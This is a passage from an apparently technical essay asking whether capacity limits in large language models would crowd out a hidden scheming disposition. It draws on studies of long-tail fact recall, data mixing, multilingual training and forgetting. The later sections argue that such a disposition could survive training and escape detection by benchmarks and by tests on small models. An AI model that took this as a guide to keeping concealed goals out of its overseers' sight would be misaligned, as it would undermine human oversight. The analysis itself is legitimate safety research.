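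On these assumptions, all the loss that more parameters could remove comes from facts ranked beyond the cut-off. If the distribution is slightly steeper, with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.35, the missed mentions shrink as 1/K^0.35, which matches the parameter term of the Chinchilla law. About 55% of the remaining loss then comes from facts ranked between K and 10K, the rarest of which come up 22 times less often than a fact at the cut-off. I chose the steepness to produce the match with the law, so the match is not evidence for the account. Some of the reducible loss could also come from weaknesses in skills unrelated to rare facts, such as following a long argument.

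### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, provided the classic evidence that real models depend on frequency in this way. They used software to find named people, places and things in several pretraining datasets, then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

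People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model couldn't answer them either.

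On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy across the BLOOM family rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By extrapolation, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 10^15. Both estimates extend the line at least several thousandfold beyond the largest model. They also hold the training text fixed, so they indicate how little size alone helps when a fact is scarce in the data.

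### A test built from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, extends this work to recent models. It has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata and often ask for the year in which a university, bridge or sports club was founded, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. The remaining 97 are manual or supplementary additions. The questions are meant to ask only for facts a model can't work out. Someone who knows roughly when universities were founded can narrow a founding year to about 500 possibilities, but picking the right one still takes about 9 bits.

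Six "landmark" models define the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answers correctly. After removing 89 questions with ambiguous names or faulty answers, Li tested 93 open models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model's score is its average over the tiers, and scores rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters (R² = 0.91).

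Much of that slope follows from the way the test was built. The first five landmarks range from 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, a factor of 2,000. A model that answered every question up to its own landmark's tier and none above it would gain four tiers, or 57 points, over that range. That is 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the measured figure. The straight line is therefore weak evidence about how facts are distributed. Kandpal and colleagues' trend is better evidence, because they didn't use models of increasing size to sort their questions. Li's test does show that models from many developers, with different data and training methods, fall near the same line. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from its score, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

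In mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted the score better (R² = 0.67) than the number of parameters active for each token (R² = 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that inactive experts store facts too. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reanalysed the first version of the test and think the gap looks larger than it is, because active parameter counts cover a narrow range, which by itself lowers R². Predictions from active parameters were typically off by a factor of 1.69, compared with 1.49 for total parameters.

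Even when a subject is well known, each fact about it apparently has to be common enough in its own right for models to learn it. For entities with Wikipedia pages in 16 or more languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%. Texts about a famous bridge include its name, for example, but few include the year it opened. For obscure entities, the figures were 30% for names and 26% for years.

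### The Densing Law and facts

Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capability per parameter keeps doubling, which they called the Densing Law. For each model, they took the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score and divided it by the number the model actually has. Among 29 open models, the highest ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. If this trend continued for everything a model does, developers could soon fit all the old content and a hidden disposition into a much smaller network.

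Facts don't follow the law. Li fitted scores on the test to both size and release date, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. With density doubling every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size should have gained 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to break the result by allowing for differences between developers and between model families, by dropping the landmarks and by changing the scoring, and it survived every time. (They also distrust the original evidence for the Densing Law, partly because its reference models were tiny.)

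Among models of a fixed size, scores on other tests rose at very different rates. They rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 0.6 on MMLU. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they rose by only 0.03 points a month, although just ten models had published scores.

This is some of the best evidence for the capacity argument. Later models of a given size have generally trained on more text, which should have exposed them to rare facts more often. If their recall still did not improve, storage may have been the limit. But the extra text could have been code, synthetic text or repeated material that contained few new mentions of obscure bridges. Larger models may also know more rare facts because they need fewer exposures to learn each one, even if smaller models still have space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an earlier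 finding that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts from text more effectively than models with 1 billion.

### How large closed models are

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, and the value of a parameter depends heavily on how many the model has. Li estimated the counts by inverting the fitted line. The 90% bands on these estimates extend about threefold in each direction, and further above 1 trillion parameters, where only a couple of open models were available to fit the line.

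Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated size from how well models remember famous texts instead. He asked models for the next word in fragments of 37 texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and compared their accuracy with that of 19 open models of known size. For mixtures of experts, the method gives only a lower bound on size. The bound held for all 16 open mixtures of experts he tested, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

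| Model | Band in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Band after corrections by Sturb and LawrenceC | Lower bound from Nikolić |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5–15 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.1–11 trillion | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5–5.1 trillion | 0.25–8.0 trillion | 0.43 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.24–2.5 trillion | 0.12–3.8 trillion | 0.41 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33–3.4 trillion | – | 0.11 trillion |
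| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07–0.75 trillion | – | – |

The centres of these bands are unreliable. The first version of the test gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC found that its code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion, which they don't trust either. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version, which no longer penalises wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion.

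Refusals lower the size estimates, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. The later Opus models refuse much more often, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at a fraction of the size of Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, and scored 21.5 points lower overall.

None of these estimates covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, repeats a rumour that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters. It also puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion and Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion, both above the range of Li's calibration. For the largest current models, a working figure of 1 trillion is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. With a larger figure, each parameter would reduce loss by less, which would weaken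 the capacity argument.

### Knowledge and code

If storage limits factual recall more than skills, the best split of compute between parameters and data should depend on the ability. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of training compute. At each level, they found the model size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions and programming tasks. The best models for knowledge questions had more parameters and were trained on less text than the usual optimum, while the best models for code had fewer parameters and were trained on more text.

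The training mixture could have caused this, since it was 58% knowledge-rich documents and only 20% code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the shares at the smallest level of computation, from 22% to 85% for knowledge and from 11% to over 80% for code. Both abilities needed more parameters as their share grew. But at equal shares, knowledge needed more parameters than code, and the number it needed rose faster as its share grew. They suspect that code is easier to compress, which agrees with the higher scaling exponent for program text mentioned earlier.

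So the abilities most likely to be short of capacity are those that depend on many separate facts. If a second policy took up space, a model would probably lose some birth dates and founding years before it lost any programming skill. However, the gap between the two abilities was widest at low levels of compute, and even the largest model in the study was less than a hundredth the size of a 1-trillion-parameter model. The knowledge tests also included MMLU questions, many of which concern common facts.

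### Support beyond question answering

Most evidence on the long tail comes from questions with short answers, and Kandpal and colleagues left open whether other tasks behave the same way. This matters for the capacity argument because training lowers the loss on all text, and trivia is only a small part of that text.

*Linger and Lose* (2026) comes closest to dividing the loss by type of content. It trained small networks on text about invented people, with weights stored at various precisions, and measured knowledge of individuals separately from knowledge of the sentence templates. At low precision, networks with 10 million parameters retained only about a fifth of the information about individuals. Knowledge of the templates was almost the same at every precision, even when each weight could take only three values. When capacity is scarce, then, a network loses particular facts before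 it loses the patterns that many texts share. The networks are tiny and the text artificial, but this is the order that the frequency account predicts.

Scattered evidence from other tasks suggests that rarity might impair some skills as well as recall. *CoLoTa* (2025) tests common-sense reasoning about obscure entities because earlier work had looked almost entirely at recall. It cites a study in which models with advanced coding skills did considerably worse on tasks with infrequent labels. But such failures need not come from a lack of capacity.

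Nikolić's results fit the long-tail account less well. *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible are among the most copied texts on the web, yet larger models still predict them better, up to the largest open models he tested. A defender of the account could answer that a book contains far more bits than a founding year, and that any one sentence in it is rarer than the book's fame suggests, especially if developers remove duplicate documents. Both replies are plausible, but they widen "rare fact" to cover almost any detail that a model hasn't memorised.

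None of these studies measures how much of a large model's remaining loss comes from rare content and how much from common content. The account is well supported for factual questions and reasonably well supported for the order in which small networks lose content, but applying it to ordinary text is mostly extrapolation.

### A million displaced bits

Suppose, for illustration, that a scheming disposition displaces a million bits of facts from a model with 1 trillion parameters. If each fact takes 10 bits, about what it takes to store the year something was founded, the model would lose 100,000 facts. That is a thousandth as many as the 100 million entries in *GPTKB v1.5*, a database of facts extracted from GPT-4.1.

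The model would first lose the facts it could only just learn. Recall rises mainly between 10 and 100 exposures. If each of these facts is mentioned 100 times in a training corpus of 20 trillion tokens, it comes up once every 200 billion tokens, and some fact from the whole group comes up once every 2 million. If people ask about facts as often as text mentions them, a user who reads 10,000 tokens of the model's output a day would come across a missing fact about once every 200 days.

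Completely forgetting a 10-bit fact adds 6.9 nats of loss each time the fact comes up, or 0.0000035 nats per token when spread over 2 million tokens. The scaling law gives a figure some 300 times lower. At the 1 bit per parameter that networks stored after 100 exposures, the lost facts occupied a million parameters, which at this size reduce the loss by about 0.00000001 nats per token. For the two estimates to match, each displaced fact would have to appear in the corpus about a third of a time on average, and no network could learn such facts.

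The likely explanation is that the last parameters of so large a model hold far less than 1 bit each of useful facts. Filling the whole model at 1 bit per parameter would take 100 billion facts of 10 bits. If each fact had to be mentioned 100 times, the corpus would need 10 trillion mentions, or one for every two tokens, and ordinary text isn't nearly so dense with facts. A small model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter would need only one mention in every 200 tokens, which is quite possible. By this estimate, the small, heavily overtrained model could be full of rare facts, while the large one would still have room after storing every fact it had seen often enough to learn. The estimate leaves out the space that language and skills take up, and larger models may need fewer mentions per fact.

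Even if the 100,000 facts did disappear, ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal it. Most of their questions are about things that appear often in text, or test skills that don't require the displaced facts. Many benchmarks also supply the relevant passage, and when Kandpal and colleagues did this, models no longer did worse on rare facts. A product that searches the web would hide a missing founding year in the same way. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on text with the names removed. This lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on one test of factual recall from 34.7% to 3.9%, but models trained this way were better at judging their own reliability when they answered from a passage.

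A test of obscure facts would hardly do better. If it drew 1,311 questions uniformly at random from a collection that had lost a thousandth of its facts, one or two answers would change, while the random choice of questions alone shifts the number correct by about 16. On Li's fitted line, a one-point drop corresponds to losing 13% of the parameters, or about 130 billion in this model. Losing a million parameters would lower the score by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point.

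## How training divides limited capacity between competing material

Losing a million bits of facts would change a large model too little to detect, so experiments on displacement use much more competing material. Researchers mix large sets of invented facts into ordinary text, or train one model on many languages, and then measure how well the model learns each part.

### Biographies mixed with web text

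Gu, Lyu and colleagues (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025) trained networks of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. The biographies follow the same pattern as Allen-Zhu and Li's. A fact counts as learned if the network can complete a sentence about it exactly.

When biographies are the only training text, as in most of those earlier tests, the amount a network stores rises in proportion to its size. When web text was mixed in, the amount stored jumped once networks passed a certain size. After training on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, the smaller networks had memorized almost nothing about the people described, but above that size accuracy rose quickly to over 60%.

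The biographies' share of the text also had a threshold, below which a network learned very little from them. A network with 70 million parameters answered 0.8% of questions correctly when biographies made up 25% of the text, 7% when they made up 30%, and 58% when they made up 45%. Longer training hardly helped. At a 20% share, the same network still answered almost no questions correctly after 512 billion tokens, although each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

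The 70-million-parameter network was large enough to hold the facts. The 320,000 biographies contain about 16 million bits, at roughly 50 bits each, and the network could store about 140 million bits, at 2 bits per parameter. It apparently used its weights for web text instead. This is good evidence that training material competes for capacity in small networks, as the capacity argument requires.

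Adding material can also raise loss by leaving less of the other text to learn from, even if the new material takes up little capacity. When biographies replaced 30% of the web text, a 410-million-parameter network's loss on web text rose by 0.05, although it had learned hardly any of the biographies. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts a rise of about 0.04 nats from the 30% cut in web text alone.

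### The going rate for capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing training to packing a knapsack. Someone with limited space should first pack whatever is worth most for the space it takes. An ideal learner would likewise give each unit of capacity to whatever lowers the loss most.

Suppose that biographies make up a share r of the text and that each fact comes up with frequency p within them. Storing one more bit about a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by rp. Let F(m) be the lowest loss on web text that a learner can reach with m bits of capacity. Spending one more bit on web text lowers the average loss by (1 − r) × |F′(m)|, where F′ is the slope of F. A learner with M bits in total should therefore start storing biographies only when

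rp > (1 − r) × |F′(M)|

If web loss follows a power law, F(m) = C + A/m^α, its slope has size αA/m^(α+1). Setting the two sides equal gives the threshold capacity:

M* = [(1 − r)αA / (rp)]^(1/(α+1))

Below M*, each bit of capacity reduces loss more when it stores web text, so the learner stores no biographies. Above M*, every additional bit goes to biographies until the learner has stored them all, which is why its knowledge of them jumps. For a single fact, the lowest frequency worth storing is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

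Gu and colleagues tested this prediction by giving 10,000 biographies unequal frequencies. The threshold frequency fell as 1/M^1.152. This exponent is reasonably close to the 1.283 they predicted from the loss on web text. The account also explains why discarding half of a set of 1.28 million biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 37%, since each remaining biography then came up twice as often.

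The slope in the threshold condition is the reduction in loss from adding one parameter, expressed per bit. To be stored, new material has to reduce loss by more than this for each bit it takes up. The estimates in the table come from the refitted Chinchilla law and assume that each parameter stores 1 bit and that each stored bit reduces loss by 0.69 nats whenever the fact comes up.

| Parameters | Rarest fact worth storing | Mentions in a compute-optimal corpus |
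|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | one mention per 6 billion tokens | 4 |
| 70 billion | one mention per 1.7 trillion tokens | 0.8 |
| 1 trillion | one mention per 60 trillion tokens | 0.3 |

An ideal learner with 1 trillion parameters would store every fact that appeared even once in its training text. Real models of that size miss many such facts, probably because they need tens of exposures to learn one. In a small, overtrained network with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, a fact would need about 350 mentions to be worth storing, so the network could reasonably leave out facts that appeared hundreds of times.

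The same rate applies to a disposition. If one took up a million bits in the largest network, it would have to lower the average loss by about 0.00000001 nats to be worth storing. If it affected only one token in a million, it would have to lower the loss on those tokens by about 0.01 nats. These are very small improvements, but a disposition that did not improve prediction at all would still not be worth storing.

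### What another language costs

Researchers call the loss of quality from training one network on many languages the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it as part of a study of 774 training runs, with networks of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For this part, they trained on up to 50 languages in equal shares and fitted the loss on each language with

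L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. The other letters are fitted constants. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that each added language increases the part of the loss due to limited size. The negative ψ means that text in one language helps a little with the others.

Suppose a developer multiplies the number of languages by s and wants the size term to stay the same. The new number of parameters, N′, must satisfy

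A(sK)^φ/N′^α = A·K^φ/N^α

so N′/N = s^(φ/α). Longpre and colleagues give the result for four times as many languages as 1.4 times the parameters. Doubling the number of languages is half as far on a logarithmic scale, so it takes √1.4, or about 1.18 times. Total training text must also grow, but only by 2.74 times for four times the languages, so each language can manage with 32% less.

If the languages shared no parameters, each would have N/K of its own, the size term would be A·K^α/N^α, and φ would equal α. Adding a second language would then require 100% more parameters. The measured increase is 18%, so most of what a network stores for one language is evidently useful for another as well.

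The penalty also shrinks as networks grow. Doubling the number of languages raises the size term by about 8%, since 2^0.11 is 1.08. The published multipliers imply that α is about 0.45, so the penalty would be about 1/22 as large in a network 1,000 times larger. The same study found that pairs of languages that interfere in small networks interfere much less in larger ones.

If a second policy were as hard to store as a second language, it would increase the part of the loss that depends on model size by about 8%. Under the Chinchilla law, that part is 0.032 nats for a model with 1 trillion parameters, so the loss would rise by about 0.0025 nats. Offsetting the rise would take 180 billion more parameters. Nobody supposes that scheming takes up nearly that much capacity, so the estimate is useful mainly as a generous upper bound.

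### Capacity and other causes of the penalty

The multilingual penalty may have causes besides limited capacity. With a fixed training budget, each new language leaves less text for the others, and updates for one language can undo what the network has learned about another.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) held English at 40 billion tokens and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. In a 3-billion-parameter model, loss on English was 2.678 with either number of languages when the other languages appeared in their natural proportions. When the researchers gave more weight to rare languages, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707 as languages were added. They attribute the increase to the model's finite capacity and the poor quality of text in rare languages.

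The threshold account suggests another reason for the flat result. In natural proportions, most of the added languages make up a tiny share of the text, so the network may have stored too little about them to displace any English. The law fitted by Longpre and colleagues also suggests that related languages help. Under that law, if languages are added to a compute-optimal network's training without removing any text in the old ones, the benefit from the negative ψ almost exactly cancels the harm from the positive φ. A hidden disposition would bring no such benefit, because it supplies no text.

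More recent work is similarly divided. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. The proof gives each concept one list of numbers, shared by all languages, and appends a short list that identifies the language. The number of languages this second list can distinguish grows exponentially with its length, and 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

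In practice, Bafna and colleagues' small networks got worse with more languages in four of eight set-ups. The other four generally kept plenty of text for the languages they were tested on. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the decline comes from data and training conditions. But the proof covers only how a network represents concepts that all languages share. It leaves out the weights that turn text into those concepts, and any words or ideas specific to one language.

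Very small networks show a much larger penalty. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a 1.49-million-parameter network to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. Its average score over ten languages peaked when it learned two languages together and was about 40% lower when it learned twelve. When the total amount of text was held constant, the drop was 52%. Extra text therefore didn't cause the drop, but with a fixed total, the network also sees less of each language as more are added. Rahbar acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish a lack of capacity from interference between languages.

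*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which studies networks that read text as images, comes closer to isolating the effect of capacity. With the amount of text per language fixed, adding languages lowered scores on all five tests, and using a larger network more than made up for the drop. This suggests that the smaller network was short of capacity, but a larger network may also learn more from each exposure to the text.

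Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested this second possibility. They withheld a rare task from training for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then reintroduced it in a concentrated batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept what they had learned and added to it. The narrow networks failed even on tasks they could have represented, because frequent updates for common tasks kept overwriting what they had learned about the rare one. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters followed the same pattern, and only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks the experimenters had inserted.

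An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li also shows that networks can store fewer facts for reasons other than a shortage of capacity. When biographies of people who appeared too seldom to learn made up seven-eighths of the training set, the networks stored far fewer facts about the remaining people. Starting each useful biography with a special token, much as a web address marks a reliable source, reversed much of this decline. The token helped the networks tell which text was worth learning, without adding capacity.

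Junk text has a similar effect on small networks. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added documents of random made-up words, or real documents with their words shuffled, to a sample of web text. The junk raised the loss on ordinary text in networks with 15 million parameters, but this increase shrank as networks grew. At 330 million parameters and with enough training, most of the mixtures containing shuffled documents produced better networks than the web sample alone, because shuffled documents still contain some information about which words belong together.

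These experiments are evidence that storing more material raises loss in small networks, and that part of the increase comes from difficulty learning the material rather than from a lack of room for it. Both effects shrink as networks grow, so for large models the fitted penalty for adding languages probably overstates the effect of a shortage of room alone.

### Squeezing out a useless disposition

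In the purest form of the knapsack account, an ideal learner would drop a disposition that didn't help prediction and store almost any fact in its place. The capacity argument would then succeed even if the disposition raised the loss by only a billionth of a nat.

But real training does not search through all the ways to fill a network. It adjusts the weights it already has, in the direction that helps on the latest batch. The theory of Huang and colleagues gives an idea of how hard this pushes. In their simplified networks, the pull of common tasks on what the network represents is at most

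2√(λδ)

where λ is the strength of the tasks' strongest feature and δ is how much of the tasks the network has yet to capture. As the network grows, δ can shrink towards zero and the pull weakens. This is why rare skills survive in large networks, and it would help a useless disposition survive there as well.

Weight decay might still erode such a disposition, because gradients from the loss would not maintain its weights. That pressure would exist even in a network with plenty of spare capacity, so it has little to do with a capacity shortage. It would also have less effect on weights that the disposition shared with useful abilities, because the gradients would keep restoring them.

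A second reply is that a scheming disposition may be useful. The schemer's motive drives the behaviour that training rewards, so removing the motive alone could make the model worse. On the knapsack account, the disposition could then reduce loss by far more per unit of capacity than the minimum needed for training to keep it.

This reply weakens the claim that training would delete the disposition, but the disposition would still take up capacity. If an honest motive could produce the same behaviour with fewer bits, an ideal learner would learn that motive instead and use the bits saved for something else. Carlsmith, however, thinks the scheming motive might be the one that needs fewer bits.

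It may also be hard for gradient descent to replace one motive with the other in small steps. Gu and colleagues treat facts as divisible, so each stored bit lowers the loss by itself, but a partly formed motive may not lower it at all. If so, gradient descent would have difficulty building a scheming disposition unless its early stages were useful in some other way. Once the disposition was in place and driving good performance, however, weakening it slightly could raise the loss before any replacement was ready.

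The capacity argument is weakest for a disposition that forms during post-training. The value of a bit of capacity, as calculated above, depends on how much it helps predict web text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards success at tasks, so a birth date that no task calls for has no value under that objective, even if forgetting it would raise the pretraining loss. A disposition could use the capacity that stored the date without reducing reward. Post-training can also bypass the thresholds by presenting the new material often. Huang and colleagues note that it can teach small models tasks that they have the capacity for but fail to learn from a broad mixture. How much a model forgets in the process matters to the capacity argument only if training still penalises the forgetting.

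Thresholds also make small models a poor guide to large ones. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracked whether models learned to compare entities instead of relying on shortcuts, such as how often each name appears. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never did. The 13-billion-parameter model learned after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after 400 billion. If a scheming disposition also has a threshold, competition for capacity could keep it out of every small model that researchers test but still allow it in a frontier model.

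### Biographies, languages and motives

Invented biographies are close to the worst case for storage. Nothing else in the training text helps to predict where an invented person was born, so each fact needs its own bits and lowers the loss only when that fact comes up. The derivation by Gu and colleagues assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information.

A disposition should take up much less capacity, because a capable model already has the concepts it would use. The disposition adds something closer to a procedure that connects those concepts and determines when the model acts on them. Procedures must also appear often enough in training to be learned, but that threshold is far lower. In another test by Gu and colleagues, a network with 70 million parameters learned to find the largest of 30 numbers, with 60% accuracy, from fewer than 3,500 different examples. These made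 up less than 0.01% of its training text, whereas the biographies had to make up about 30% before a network of the same size learned even a few of them. Every example of a procedure uses the same few stored bits, which also work on inputs the network has never seen.

A second language falls between the two. It shares most of its concepts with the first but adds tens of thousands of words, its own grammar and many local facts. The construction by Bafna and colleagues is in some ways a better model of a disposition than any real language, since it keeps one set of concepts and adds a small marker that changes how the network uses them. A disposition would also need weights to set the marker and act on it, and how much it raised the loss would depend on how many weights that took.

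## What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. It often makes the model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A scheming disposition that formed in post-training would also be added to weights that already encode earlier learning. Forgetting therefore looks like direct evidence that a model has no room for anything new.

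But fine-tuning can also make a model lose old abilities even if half its network is unused. Fine-tuning on legal documents rewards only good predictions about legal documents. Each step also changes weights that serve other purposes, and nothing in the training data changes them back.

The test for spare capacity described earlier can also distinguish displacement from drift. In the simplest version, an experimenter mixes a little of the old training text into the new. The old text adds no capacity, so if it prevents the forgetting and the network still learns the new material equally well, the weights had room for both.

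### One per cent of old text

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran this test on a large scale. They pretrained five networks with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned each network on twelve kinds of text, including code, emails and medical abstracts, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. Between 0% and 5% of the fine-tuning mixture came from the original web text. In each of 1,500 runs, they stopped where the network best predicted unseen text of the new kind, and measured its loss on web text. The results fit

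L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where L₀ is the loss on web text before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of old text. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. The average error is 0.49%.

Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with the size of the network. Mixing in a fraction p of old text has the same effect as multiplying the network's size, N, by 1 + Bp. For scientific papers, B is 544, so a network trained with 1% old text forgets as little as a network 6.4 times its size trained with none. The table shows what the published constants imply for fine-tuning on 30 million tokens, leaving out E.

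| New text | 41 million parameters, no old text | Same, 1% old text | 1.27 billion parameters, no old text | Same, 1% old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.76 nats | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Scientific papers | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Program code | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% of old text is enough to prevent forgetting. This slightly overstates the effect, which is a 28-fold reduction in damage for mathematics problems but only a halving for Wikipedia.

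The old text hardly changed how well the networks learned the new material, and a little of it even helped when new text was scarce. Very little old text was enough to limit forgetting, and in one run the network had seen only about 600,000 tokens of it by the time it performed best, around 0.01% of its pretraining text or less. A sample that small can't have retaught the network everything it would otherwise have lost, so it must have kept the weights from changing in ways that erased content they still had room to store.

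Bethune and colleagues attribute the heavier forgetting in small networks to a lack of capacity, and interpret p as the share of parameters that the network assigns to the old text. Their test counts against this, because adding the old text does not give a network with 41 million parameters any more of them. Small networks may forget more because each weight serves more purposes, so a change made for one disturbs more of the others. Such interference would not necessarily stop the network from holding both kinds of text.

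The constant E is about 0.05 nats for every kind of text, and Bethune and colleagues think it would remain even if all the fine-tuning text were old. Fine-tuning raises the learning rate again, which undoes some of the benefit of lowering it at the end of pretraining. A 0.05-nat rise in loss after fine-tuning may therefore have nothing to do with new content.

### Replay from the model's own samples

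Marek and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write the old text, so the text contained only what the model already knew. They trained a network with 2 million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. With ordinary training, the network completely lost each earlier task as it learned the next. When they mixed in self-generated examples of the earlier tasks, the network lost none of them.

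They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions on text it had generated itself almost entirely prevented the drop in its average score on three science and general-knowledge tests. Developers usually overtrain models of this size, so the result suggests that even an ordinary small commercial model has some spare capacity. However, the tests are multiple-choice, and the pruning experiments showed that such tests can miss a lot of damage.

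The method can also detect when a network is full, as it did in the Spanish experiment described earlier, where the network was trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. In a separate comparison of networks of many sizes and training lengths, replay reduced forgetting far more than additional size did. Drift therefore seems to be the main cause of forgetting at the ratios of text to parameters that developers commonly use, and lack of room seems to become the main cause only under extreme overtraining.

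### The dispute over model size

If forgetting came from a lack of room, larger models should forget less. Studies disagree about whether they do.

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found that larger pretrained image models forgot much less than smaller ones. They trained each model to tell five kinds of object apart, then five other kinds. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. Size gave no clear benefit to models that had not been pretrained. Extra capacity should have helped those models too, so capacity alone can't explain the result. In the larger pretrained models, the internal representations of different classes overlapped less, which Ramasesh and colleagues suggest partly explains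 why those models forgot less.

A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite for language models in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained BLOOMZ models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five writing tasks in turn. The average relative drop on MMLU rose from 9.5% for the smallest model to 18.4% for the largest.

This trend is weak evidence about capacity, because the small models had little knowledge to lose. The smallest fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so both lost nearly all the knowledge that the test could detect. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the larger models' higher starting scores may explain the trend. Their comparison of two models of the same size is more informative. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that had already received general instruction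 training, lost 18% of its MMLU score on average, against 35% for the original LLaMA.

In *CapTrack*, the broadest recent study, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting. They fine-tuned seven open models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical material, then compared each with its original version on 28 benchmarks covering habits and reliability as well as knowledge. Model family mattered more than size, with Qwen models generally more stable than Llama and Gemma models. Larger models did retain a few abilities better. For example, smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources, and small and medium ones lost more in mathematics.

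Much of what CapTrack counts as forgetting could not result from displacement. Training on example answers made the Gemma models' responses 39% less verbose and cut their use of features such as bullet points and tables by 47%. A model does not start writing shorter answers because it lacks the capacity for longer ones. Some losses were also reversible. Llama models' instruction-following fell by 13.5%, but after further training on pairs of better and worse answers it was only 1.7% below its original level. The later training could have taught the skill again, but more likely the models still had it and had stopped using it.

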